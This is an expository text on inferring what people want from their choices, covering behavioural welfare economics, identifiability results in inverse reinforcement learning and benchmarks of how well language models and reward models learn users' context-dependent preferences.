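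### What people who ignore the frame reveal

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires a record of the same person choosing under different frames, but most records show each person choosing under only one. Goldin and Reck work out what we can still learn about a group from such records.

Suppose researchers give people a form with options A and B, and choose at random which one is already ticked. 80 per cent of people choose A when A is ticked, and 30 per cent choose A when B is ticked. Assume that the tick doesn't change what anyone prefers, that nobody would choose the unticked option on both forms, and that anyone who would choose the same option on both forms prefers that option.

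| What people would do on the two forms | Share | How we can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A on both | 30% | They choose A even when B is ticked |
| Choose B on both | 20% | They choose B even when A is ticked |
| Leave the tick where it is | 50% | They are everyone else |

Half of the people are consistent, and 60 per cent of those people prefer A. The researchers know this even though they can't tell whether any particular person who left A ticked is consistent.

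The preferences of the other half remain unknown. Without another assumption, the share of the whole group that prefers A could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone in that half prefers B, to 80 per cent, if everyone in it prefers A.

The range is even wider if some people move against the tick, perhaps because they dislike being pushed. If 10 per cent do this, only 20 per cent always choose A and 10 per cent always choose B, so two-thirds of the consistent people prefer A. At most 20 per cent could do this. Everyone who is consistent would then prefer A, but the share of the whole group that prefers A could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent.

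Goldin and Reck suggest learning more by changing how easily the frame sways people, for example by varying the time pressure. Suppose that when people have longer to decide, 65 per cent choose A when it is ticked and 35 per cent when B is ticked. Now 35 per cent always choose A and 35 per cent always choose B. The extra time has made another 20 per cent of the group consistent, of whom 5 points went to A and 15 to B. Only a quarter of these people prefer A, compared with 60 per cent of those who were consistent from the start. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that people who follow a frame want the same things as people who ignore it. (This calculation assumes that extra time makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change what people prefer.)

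Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment in its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, 49.1 per cent of new employees joined, and afterwards 85.9 per cent did. If automatic enrolment led nobody to stay out who would otherwise have joined, 63.2 per cent of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to join.

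Estimates for all employees depend on assumptions about those who followed the default. If they have the same preferences as consistent colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay, 75 per cent of employees prefer to join. If people in each of these groups follow the default mainly because the choice matters less to them, the figure is 69 per cent. Without either assumption, it could be from 49.1 to 85.9 per cent.

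People who choose consistently can also be wrong. An employee who always puts off saving might decline the pension under both policies and regret it at 65. The method would count that refusal as a preference, because it can detect only the errors that the observed frame causes.

Developers could apply the same calculation to ratings of AI answers if they randomised which answer appears first. They would learn how many raters ignore the order, but an assistant that works for Ann needs to know whether she is one of them. The assistant could ask her twice, with the order reversed the second time, although her first choice might affect her second.

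### Is there a preference behind the frame?

Goldin and Reck assume that people whose choices depend on how the options are framed still prefer one option, even though their choices don't reveal it. Infante and colleagues doubt that such a preference always exists. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which economists treat context-dependent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Nobody explains how that agent makes its choices, although economists do explain how the shell distorts them.

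They test the idea with an imaginary person called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but the same feelings. This improved Joe knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can still take whichever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but he might have to invent it, in which case the original Joe could hardly have had it all along.

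Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and it is reasonable to say they wanted to pay less. Their objection is strongest where a person has to weigh different kinds of things against each other and has no settled way of doing so.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden count among their main targets *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, because it endorses purifying preferences of mistakes. They later acknowledged, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people,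 has limitations too.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies more directly by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be the one that would best fit the person's other attitudes, without our having to imagine a second reasoner inside them. This answers the complaint about psychology but not the one about cake and fruit, since two rankings might fit the rest of Joe's attitudes equally well.

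The criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, because the rule doesn't claim that a complete ranking exists. It would leave cake and fruit unranked. Goldin and Reck also allow for the sceptical view. If people who follow the frame have no preference that matters, the 60 per cent in the example is the final answer, and the range from 30 to 80 per cent measures nothing.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts economists' methods by the principle they use to infer welfare from choices. Some methods require that what is good for a person does not depend on context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, the idea that people are the best judges of their own good. Applied mechanically, the first principle would overrule the guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness, and the second would accept choices people make only because a food is at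 the front of the counter.

### Would the person stand by the difference?

One approach between these extremes is to show people both their choices, point out what differed between the situations, and ask whether that difference should matter. If they say yes, the learner should treat the two situations as offering different options. If they say no, the learner should treat the difference as a frame and ask which choice, if either, they stand by.

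This test uses the person's own reasons rather than an observer's list of rational ones, so the thirteenth guest can pass it. A person can also answer that they have no preference. Sen's guest would pass easily, but a customer who learned that the third hotel had changed her mind probably would not.

Infante and colleagues describe two preferences of the statistician Leonard Savage that together contradict expected utility theory, which he had helped to found. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

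Savage then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide all the gambles. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he took, and tickets 1 to 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. He concluded that tickets 12 to 100 were irrelevant and reversed his preference in the second pair, though he still felt drawn to his original answers.

Savage's tickets were themselves a new frame, and someone shown a different one might have defended their original choices. People also give way to pressure, as several students did when researchers questioned their preference reversals. A learner should therefore ask at different times and in different words, without hinting at which answer it expects, and give less weight to answers that change.

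The effect of a pension default is fairly clearly not part of what a person values. An employee who would stay in a pension if enrolled automatically, but would never have signed up herself, is unlikely to say that the default is a good reason to save. We still wouldn't know whether she wants the pension, though, and she may have to think about that for the first time.

Changes across social roles are less uniform. Nobody asked the adolescents from immigrant families in Germany whether they stood by valuing conformity in one role and not in another. They might well have, since conforming in each role meant conforming to different people. But a manager who is honest at home and misleads customers at work might be ashamed if someone pointed out the difference.

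If Ann tips more with friends because a large table is more work, she will say so. If she does it to impress them, she may disown the motive out of embarrassment, or say it's because of the extra work. The test shows which differences in their choices people are willing to defend, but not always why they choose differently.

In an emergency, a person's priorities may change because the needs do. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, asked 33 people online how to share out a scarce cure in an imaginary epidemic. Each person answered 20 questions, choosing between two plans that gave priority to groups such as older people, caregivers or essential workers, and explained each choice in writing. The researchers then estimated a rule of the form

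value of an outcome = sum over all groups of weight × (share of the group cured, up to a limit)

A person can follow one such rule and still change priorities. Suppose the rule gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a limit of 40 per cent cured, and older people a weight of 2 and a limit of 80 per cent. Leaving aside people who belong to both groups, curing one more per cent of caregivers is worth more than curing one more per cent of older people until 40 per cent of caregivers are cured. After that, curing more caregivers is worth nothing, and older people take priority. A learner that ignored how many people were already cured would infer that the person had changed their mind.

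In the averaged results, caregivers came first when few people were cured. Older people and those who had followed public health advice became more important as more people were cured. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the sample was too small to establish statistical significance. Part of the result also follows from the formula, because a group with a positive weight must lose its priority once it reaches its limit.

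In the written explanations, one participant justified a choice by the large number of older and medically vulnerable people cured. Another didn't want to give scarce medicine to people with less of their lives ahead of them, and expected essential workers to do more for society in future. These reasons are defensible, but none of them explains why priorities should change as more people are cured. All the questions concerned the same epidemic, so the study can't show whether people use different principles in an emergency and in an ordinary hospital.

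Chen and colleagues mention a real emergency in which staff changed their principle. When a storm made it impossible to evacuate every patient from Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, staff first favoured the most vulnerable. Over several days, they moved towards favouring those who stood to benefit most. They may have concluded that this was right when they could help only some people, or they may have been exhausted.

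Discarding their later choices as suspect would remove most of the evidence about what they value in such conditions. It would be better to ask them, once they had rested, whether they would write the principle behind those choices into the hospital's plan for the next storm. If so, a learner should treat the emergency as a reason for the change. If not, an assistant that copied those choices would repeat something they regret.

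## Can enough varied situations reveal what a person wants?

Asking people whether they stand by a change in their behaviour works only if they answer honestly and thoughtfully. A learner that relies on behaviour alone can instead choose situations that rule out explanations of what it sees one by one. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have proved that a few well-chosen situations can be enough to reveal what a person wants, but only under strong assumptions about the person.

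In the proofs, a situation is an environment made up of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the chance that each action leads to each state. It also has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value to the person once for each step they have to wait for it. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Both reward functions fit the behaviour. An experimenter can tell them apart by moving the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, y is rewarding too, and the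 distances give some idea of how much.

Further experiments can't remove every ambiguity. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so this ambiguity doesn't matter. A reward that is equal everywhere is a different problem, because it makes all actions equally good and so fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh exclude this case by considering only agents that want something.

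### Three dinners and two environments

Suppose Ann can have dinner on Fridays with friends, with her parents or alone, and each option has a fixed reward for her. In the first environment all three are available, and she always joins her friends. Leaving ties aside, dinner with friends must have the highest reward. Since the units don't matter, the learner can set that reward at 1 and the reward for eating alone at 0. The reward for dinner with her parents, p, could still be anything below 1, including a negative number.

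In the second environment, Ann can either eat with her parents every Friday or toss a coin. Heads means eating with friends every Friday, and tails means eating alone every Friday. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 a week on average. If Ann chooses her parents, p must be at least 0.5, so only values from 0.5 to 1 still fit.

Each choice adds an inequality that the reward function must satisfy, so a new environment can shrink the set of possible reward functions but never enlarge it. If the learner next offers Ann a 75 per cent chance of eating with friends and she takes it, p must be between 0.5 and 0.75.

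Amin and Singh's method works for any number of states. To find the best state, it pairs off the states and has the agent choose within each pair, so each environment halves the number of candidates. It finds the worst state similarly. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and the method adjusts the odds until it has found that state's reward to the required precision. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,024 states, 10 environments find the best state, 10 more find the worst, and 7 more place every other reward within 0.01, for a total of 27.

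But the learner sees what the agent would do in every state of each environment, so 27 environments supply thousands of choices. The experimenter must also be able to rearrange the world at will, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Even the best single-maze method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points. Their own method picks each new maze to rule out the most reward functions if the agent responds in the least informative way.

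### Learning from occasional mistakes

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action also reveals something about how close the two are, because it makes that choice more often when they are nearly equal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that is random in this way. When it has only two actions, it chooses between them by the same formula that developers use for reward models.

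With three states and two actions in each, the learner has to find six rewards. The policy supplies only three independent numbers, one for each state, because the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1. Three numbers are therefore missing, and Cao and colleagues show exactly what they are. A reward function fits the policy if and only if it has the form

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

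Here π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of randomness, γ is the discount factor, and v is the value of being in each state, counting everything that may follow. Any choice of v gives a reward function that fits, because behaviour in one environment doesn't separate what someone enjoys now from what they expect later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit and adds that no estimation method can overcome it.

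A second environment can help separate how much a person values an activity from how much she values what it might lead to. Suppose Ann accepts 87 per cent of her manager's dinner invitations. By the reward-model formula, going is worth 1.9 points more to her than staying at home. She may enjoy the dinners, or she may go because they give her a 90 per cent chance of promotion. If e is the enjoyment and b is the value of the promotion, then e + 0.9b = 1.9. The dinners could be worth 1.9 and the promotion nothing, or the dinners 0.1 and the promotion 2. Then trouble at the company cuts the chance of promotion to 40 per cent, and Ann accepts only 80 per cent of the invitations, which puts the difference at about 1.4 points. Now e + 0.4b = 1.4, so e and b must both be 1.

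Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors in the same environment, can determine the whole reward function up to an added constant if they differ enough. Their result also fixes the scale of the rewards, but only because the learner knows λ. Amin and Singh's result cannot fix the scale. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that rescaling the rewards and the noise together can leave behaviour unchanged.

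In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. A researcher writes the environments as a table of equations and counts how many are independent. With n states, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if that number is 2n − 1. In a test on randomly generated environments with 18 states, all 100 pairs met this condition.

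They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If something changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, people's choices can't reveal how much they care about it for its own sake. Ann may be much happier on sunny days, but if the sun improves every option equally, it won't affect what she chooses. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict her behaviour, but it does if an assistant could move her to a sunnier city.

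Predicting behaviour is generally easier than determining the reward behind it. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents crossing a grid in which wind pushed them off course. The reward could never be fully determined, but after watching four agents under different wind patterns, a learner could work out the best behaviour under any other pattern. The 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes another proof that sufficiently different environments let a learner work out the best behaviour in a new one, even when they don't determine the reward.

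Rolland and colleagues suggest that a learner could also watch one person whose environment changes over time. All these results assume that the person's reward stays the same and that the learner knows how the reward produces behaviour, whether the person always takes the best action or makes random errors of a known kind.

### If the reward can change with the environment

If Ann's reward function can differ between environments, the learner can explain her behaviour in each one by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she did there and 0 to everything else. Leaving a 24 per cent tip earns 1 when she is with friends, and leaving 8 per cent earns 1 when she is alone. This explanation would fit any record of her behaviour, so the learner can't use it to predict what she will do in a new environment.

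If the reward differs in each environment, adding environments doesn't help, because each one adds its own unknowns. With three states and two actions, each environment adds six unknown rewards but only three independent observations, so ten environments leave 30 numbers undetermined. If the reward is the same in every environment, two environments can be enough.

Adding who the person is with to the description of each state doesn't solve this problem, even if we call the result a single reward function. A function with separate entries for dinners with friends and dinners alone is really two reward functions. Separating the dinners this way is much like treating tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday as different options.

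The learner can make some progress by keeping the company the same and varying what Ann's actions lead to. Cao and colleagues' theorem then applies separately to her dinners with friends and her dinners alone, and determines each reward function up to its own constant. The learner would know what Ann wants when she eats with friends and when she eats alone, but not which of the two she prefers, unless it also saw her choose between them.

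The method in *Context Matters* (2025) assumes that a person's underlying preference stays fixed while the context changes how much each feature of a situation stands out. Under this assumption, a cook who ignores a cold stove but keeps away from a hot one has cared about safety all along, so a robot doesn't have to learn a new reward from scratch. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach a robot their own preferences of this kind.

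The assumption reduces the amount of data the robot needs, but ordinary choices can't confirm it. In a simple version of the model, safety's influence on a choice is how much the person cares about safety multiplied by how much it stands out. An influence of 6 could be 2 × 3 or 3 × 2. Someone who starts to care more about safety near a hot stove would behave exactly like someone who always cared and now notices the danger. The method uses special comparison questions to tell these cases apart.

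The context may also be visible to the person but not to the learner. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a basic reward to simulated journeys, then adds a correction for each journey. In a task with two independent decisions, the corrections formed a distinct pattern for each of the four hidden contexts. Such patterns can alert a researcher that something is missing from the record. But if the corrections could take any value, they would fit any journey, so a good fit alone isn't evidence that the basic reward is right.

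### If the learner doesn't know how wants become actions

People don't always choose what is best for them, and their errors aren't purely random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce that person's policy.

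For any policy, three compatible pairs are easy to construct. Here they are for Ann.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Does what Ann does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for the rest | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for the rest | She always does what she wants least |

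None of these is a sensible account of Ann, but they all predict her behaviour perfectly.

A sensible account of someone's behavior also fits if its reward function and planner are both reversed. Suppose Ann, whose reward function is R, wants waiters to be well paid and acts fairly sensibly on that wish. A second woman has the reward function −R, so she wants waiters to be poor, but her planner treats every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, and she leaves the same tips as Ann in every restaurant. An assistant that mistook Ann for the second woman would try to make waiters poorer.

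More environments can't distinguish the two women, because the reversals cancel out in all of them. Amin and Singh can rule out reward functions by experiment only because they assume the agent chooses well. Without an assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that whatever an assistant in this position does, some possible reward function would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

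### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ann's behaviour is a million characters long. Any compatible pair also reproduces her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than that. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of Ann can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so R and −R are about equally simple.

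Armstrong and Mindermann also think a sensible account of a person would be longer than the three pairs in the table. It would have to specify which acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and people disagree about that. They argue for this claim but do not prove it. It could be wrong if the shortest program for Ann's behaviour first worked out her goals and then planned how to reach them. Even then, the three pairs would be about as short as the sensible account, so simplicity would not pick it out.

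Observing how a person reasons, as well as what she does, might help reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice who holds strong cards against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She stays in the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same act through different reasoning. A learner that could observe the steps in her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she has, if it knew what each step meant to her.

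People can usually work out what someone else wants, and they often agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. A learner can't get these assumptions from observation alone, but once it has them, it can use observation to work out what a particular person wants.

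One such assumption is that people usually act in ways that serve their goals. This rules out the woman who wants waiters to be poor and the Ann who always does what she wants least, but not the Ann who wants exactly what she does, since she never makes a mistake. To rule her out, the learner also needs an assumption about rewards, for example that nobody wants to pay more for wine because of the last two digits of their social security number.

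The learner also needs such assumptions to tell whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss someone whose behaviour changes after a manipulative advertisement. The person may now want something new and be pursuing it rationally, or may want the same thing as before and be failing to pursue it. Similarly, Ann may want different things when she tips with friends, or she may want the same things but act against them because her friends are there. A learner can explain such changes equally well by letting the planner vary with the situation or by letting the reward vary.

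### Learning people's errors from known goals

A learner could study people's errors in tasks where it already knows what they want. Suppose a student expects to finish a paper in two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. A learner that ignored planning errors might conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline. One that had seen many students underestimate how long their work would take could correct for that error.

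Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with 12 kinds of simulated agent, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. The agents moved around grids of 196 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. In one version, a neural network learned to model each agent's planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used that model to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The table shows the share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner would obtain by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 kinds of agent.

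| What the learner assumed or knew | Share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | 67% |
| The agent makes only random errors | 80% |
| The rewards in 7,000 other tasks | 90% |
| No known rewards, but the agent is close to optimal | 86% |
| Neither known rewards nor closeness to optimal | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner had 8,000 examples of behaviour, but without a starting assumption it learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

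Learning the planner can also work less well than being given it. When an agent acted optimally, a learner with an exact formula for its behaviour obtained 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need both data and existing knowledge about human biases, at least until the networks improve.

With real people, someone has to say in which tasks their goals are known. This is easy when people choose electricity tariffs, since nearly everyone wants to pay less. The learner must then assume that people make the same errors in tasks where their goals are unknown, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. This assumption looks especially doubtful given how much people's choices about risk depend on the task.

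Partial knowledge of someone's errors can still be useful, and a known error can reveal more about what they want than good judgement would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from both, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

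### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Suppose dinner with her parents is worth 0.6 to Ann, but she always treats a chance as a fifth smaller than it is. She will be indifferent between dinner with her parents and a 75 per cent chance of eating with friends, because that chance feels like 60 per cent. A learner that doesn't know about her error will conclude that dinner with her parents is worth 0.75 to her, and further experiments will make it more confident in that wrong value.

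Here, a moderate error in the model leads to a moderate error in the reward, but this isn't true in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a model can be almost exactly right about how a person behaves and still produce a very large error in the reward. However, their proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

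Hong and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models tighten that limit. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never pushes a person towards vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. In their simulations of short-sighted and overconfident agents, though, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The same was true with a model of ten real people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity.

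Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong models of behavior are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A wrong model is harmless if the person behaves as it would predict for some other reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true one. Misjudging the amount of random error can be harmless, because it may only scale all the rewards up or down.

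Other mistakes are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards. If the true rewards for two options are 0.01 and 0, and the learner infers 0 and 0.01, the numbers are almost right but the preference is backwards. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

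The experiments tested only a few particular errors, so they don't rule out the failures that the pessimistic result shows are possible. The spacecraft case is encouraging, but the researchers could tell how far each model was from the truth because they already knew that the pilots were trying to land. Nobody has a similar way to check an estimate of how much Ann values dinner with her parents.

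## Do AI systems trained on preferences learn the value or the situation?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn a user's values or the surface features that happen to go with them. The researchers invented the users and chose their values beforehand, so they could check what the models had learned.

In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to work in family medicine. An assistant might conclude either that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors, and the two conclusions would lead to different recommendations if she needed a surgeon.

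### Values and writing styles

In each test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user has made between two AI assistants. For example, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that pursues justice and writes informally. The model then predicts the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the one that pursues justice writes formally.

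Nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families followed the value in 30 per cent of their predictions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best model reached 40 per cent and the worst 23 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in three of five comparisons.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also checked their materials with people. When told which value a user preferred, people picked the option that expressed it in 91 per cent of 200 trials. They also matched options to the intended combination of value and surface feature 98 per cent of the time. The options therefore express the values clearly. But nobody asked people to do the models' task of working out the value from examples and then predicting the swapped choice, so we don't know whether people would have scored above 30 per cent.

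### Is following the style a mistake?

The examples fit both explanations equally well. By the usual rule for updating beliefs,

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples if the user follows the value / probability if the user follows the style)

The fraction is 1 however many examples the model sees, so forty examples should not change the odds. As expected, the models followed the value 31 per cent of the time after five examples and 30 per cent after forty. The models' scores therefore mostly reflect their initial assumptions.

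Whether those assumptions are wrong depends on what people are like. Someone who has chosen formal writing forty times may really like it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict a person's choices from the value. But a person who cares about avoiding harm probably wouldn't give it up for a polite tone. The two mistakes also have different consequences, since a user can easily correct an assistant's tone but may not notice that it has misjudged her values.

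When the researchers told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33 per cent. The models then knew which kind of explanation to use, but they still had to work out which value the examples had in common. When the researchers named the values, in the same tasks they had given to people, the models chose very accurately. The models seem able to recognise an option that avoids harm, but often fail to notice that avoiding harm is what a user's choices have in common.

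A single example that separated the value from the style might have corrected them, but the benchmark didn't include any. There seem to be no published results for newer models, so the 30 per cent figure may not describe the assistants people use now.

### When the reward model can't see the situation

Varied examples don't help if the learner has no information about what varied. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't given to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the day, or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

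Suppose Ann wants short answers when she is on her phone, which is 70 per cent of her conversations, and long answers when she is at her desk, which is the other 30 per cent. A reward model trained only on which answers she prefers will score short answers higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would learn the same scores from someone who mildly prefers short answers everywhere. Ann's preferences are consistent, but an assistant that always picked the higher-scoring answer would give her short answers at her desk, where she wants long ones. If the training data also recorded which device she was using, the reward model could learn both preferences.

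The scores also don't measure how much each case matters to her. Suppose an unwanted long answer wastes one minute of Ann's time, and an unwanted short answer wastes ten. Always giving short answers would waste an average of three minutes per conversation, compared with 0.7 for always giving long ones. Her choices don't show how much time she loses in each case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

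They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, standard training instead produces a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons each answer wins. This can produce odd results. Suppose the data also include two more versions of the long answer, one padded and one very padded. Ann always prefers the less padded of any two long answers, but at her desk she prefers even the very padded one to a short answer.

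| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Wins against very padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Long | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Padded | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| Very padded | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

The long answer now ranks first, although Ann still prefers the short one in 70 per cent of her conversations. Adding two answers that she would never choose has reversed the ranking. The unwanted third hotel similarly affected Ann's own choice, but here her preferences are perfectly orderly and the reversal comes from the training.

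Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness ratings alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop suggests that the data lack something relevant.

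The ranges can also make a system more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. But if the range for long answers were wide, Ann's assistant could learn from it only that her opinion of them varies, and would still have to find out when she wants them.

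### Can assistants work out which preference applies?

An assistant that remembers past conversations often has the context that a reward model lacks. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use it. One invented user is a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods in papers with Dr Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr Park. In each of 756 tests, a model reads eight past conversations in which the user reveals preferences through feedback. It then has to say which unstated preference applies to a new request.

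The score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the true preference it covers, and 100 is perfect. The table shows four of the ten models.

| | All tests | Opposite preference in another context | User has changed their mind | Only relevant conversations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
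| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Most of the ten models did best when the user had changed their mind. Kim and colleagues found that the models mainly relied on the latest conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in these tests, so this success may not reflect an ability to track change. An assistant that relied on the latest conversations would misjudge what Ann wants if her last three were on her phone and she had just sat down at her desk.

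The last column shows that much of the difficulty is in choosing which conversations to learn from. Of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86 per cent described a preference from the wrong context. Half of the worst answers from Llama 3.1 405B relied on the new request or common sense instead of the user's history. Writing a suitable answer was much easier. When given the correct preference, nine of the ten models scored above 8.5 out of 10 for satisfying it.

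Some assistants have the opposite problem and apply a preference everywhere. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a stored list of facts about a user, including preferences such as a humorous tone, and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official. The models could recall every preference when asked. The researchers counted how often the models used preferences that didn't suit the message, then repeated the test with an instruction to use only those that did.

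| | Unsuitable preferences used | With the instruction | Suitable preferences used | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

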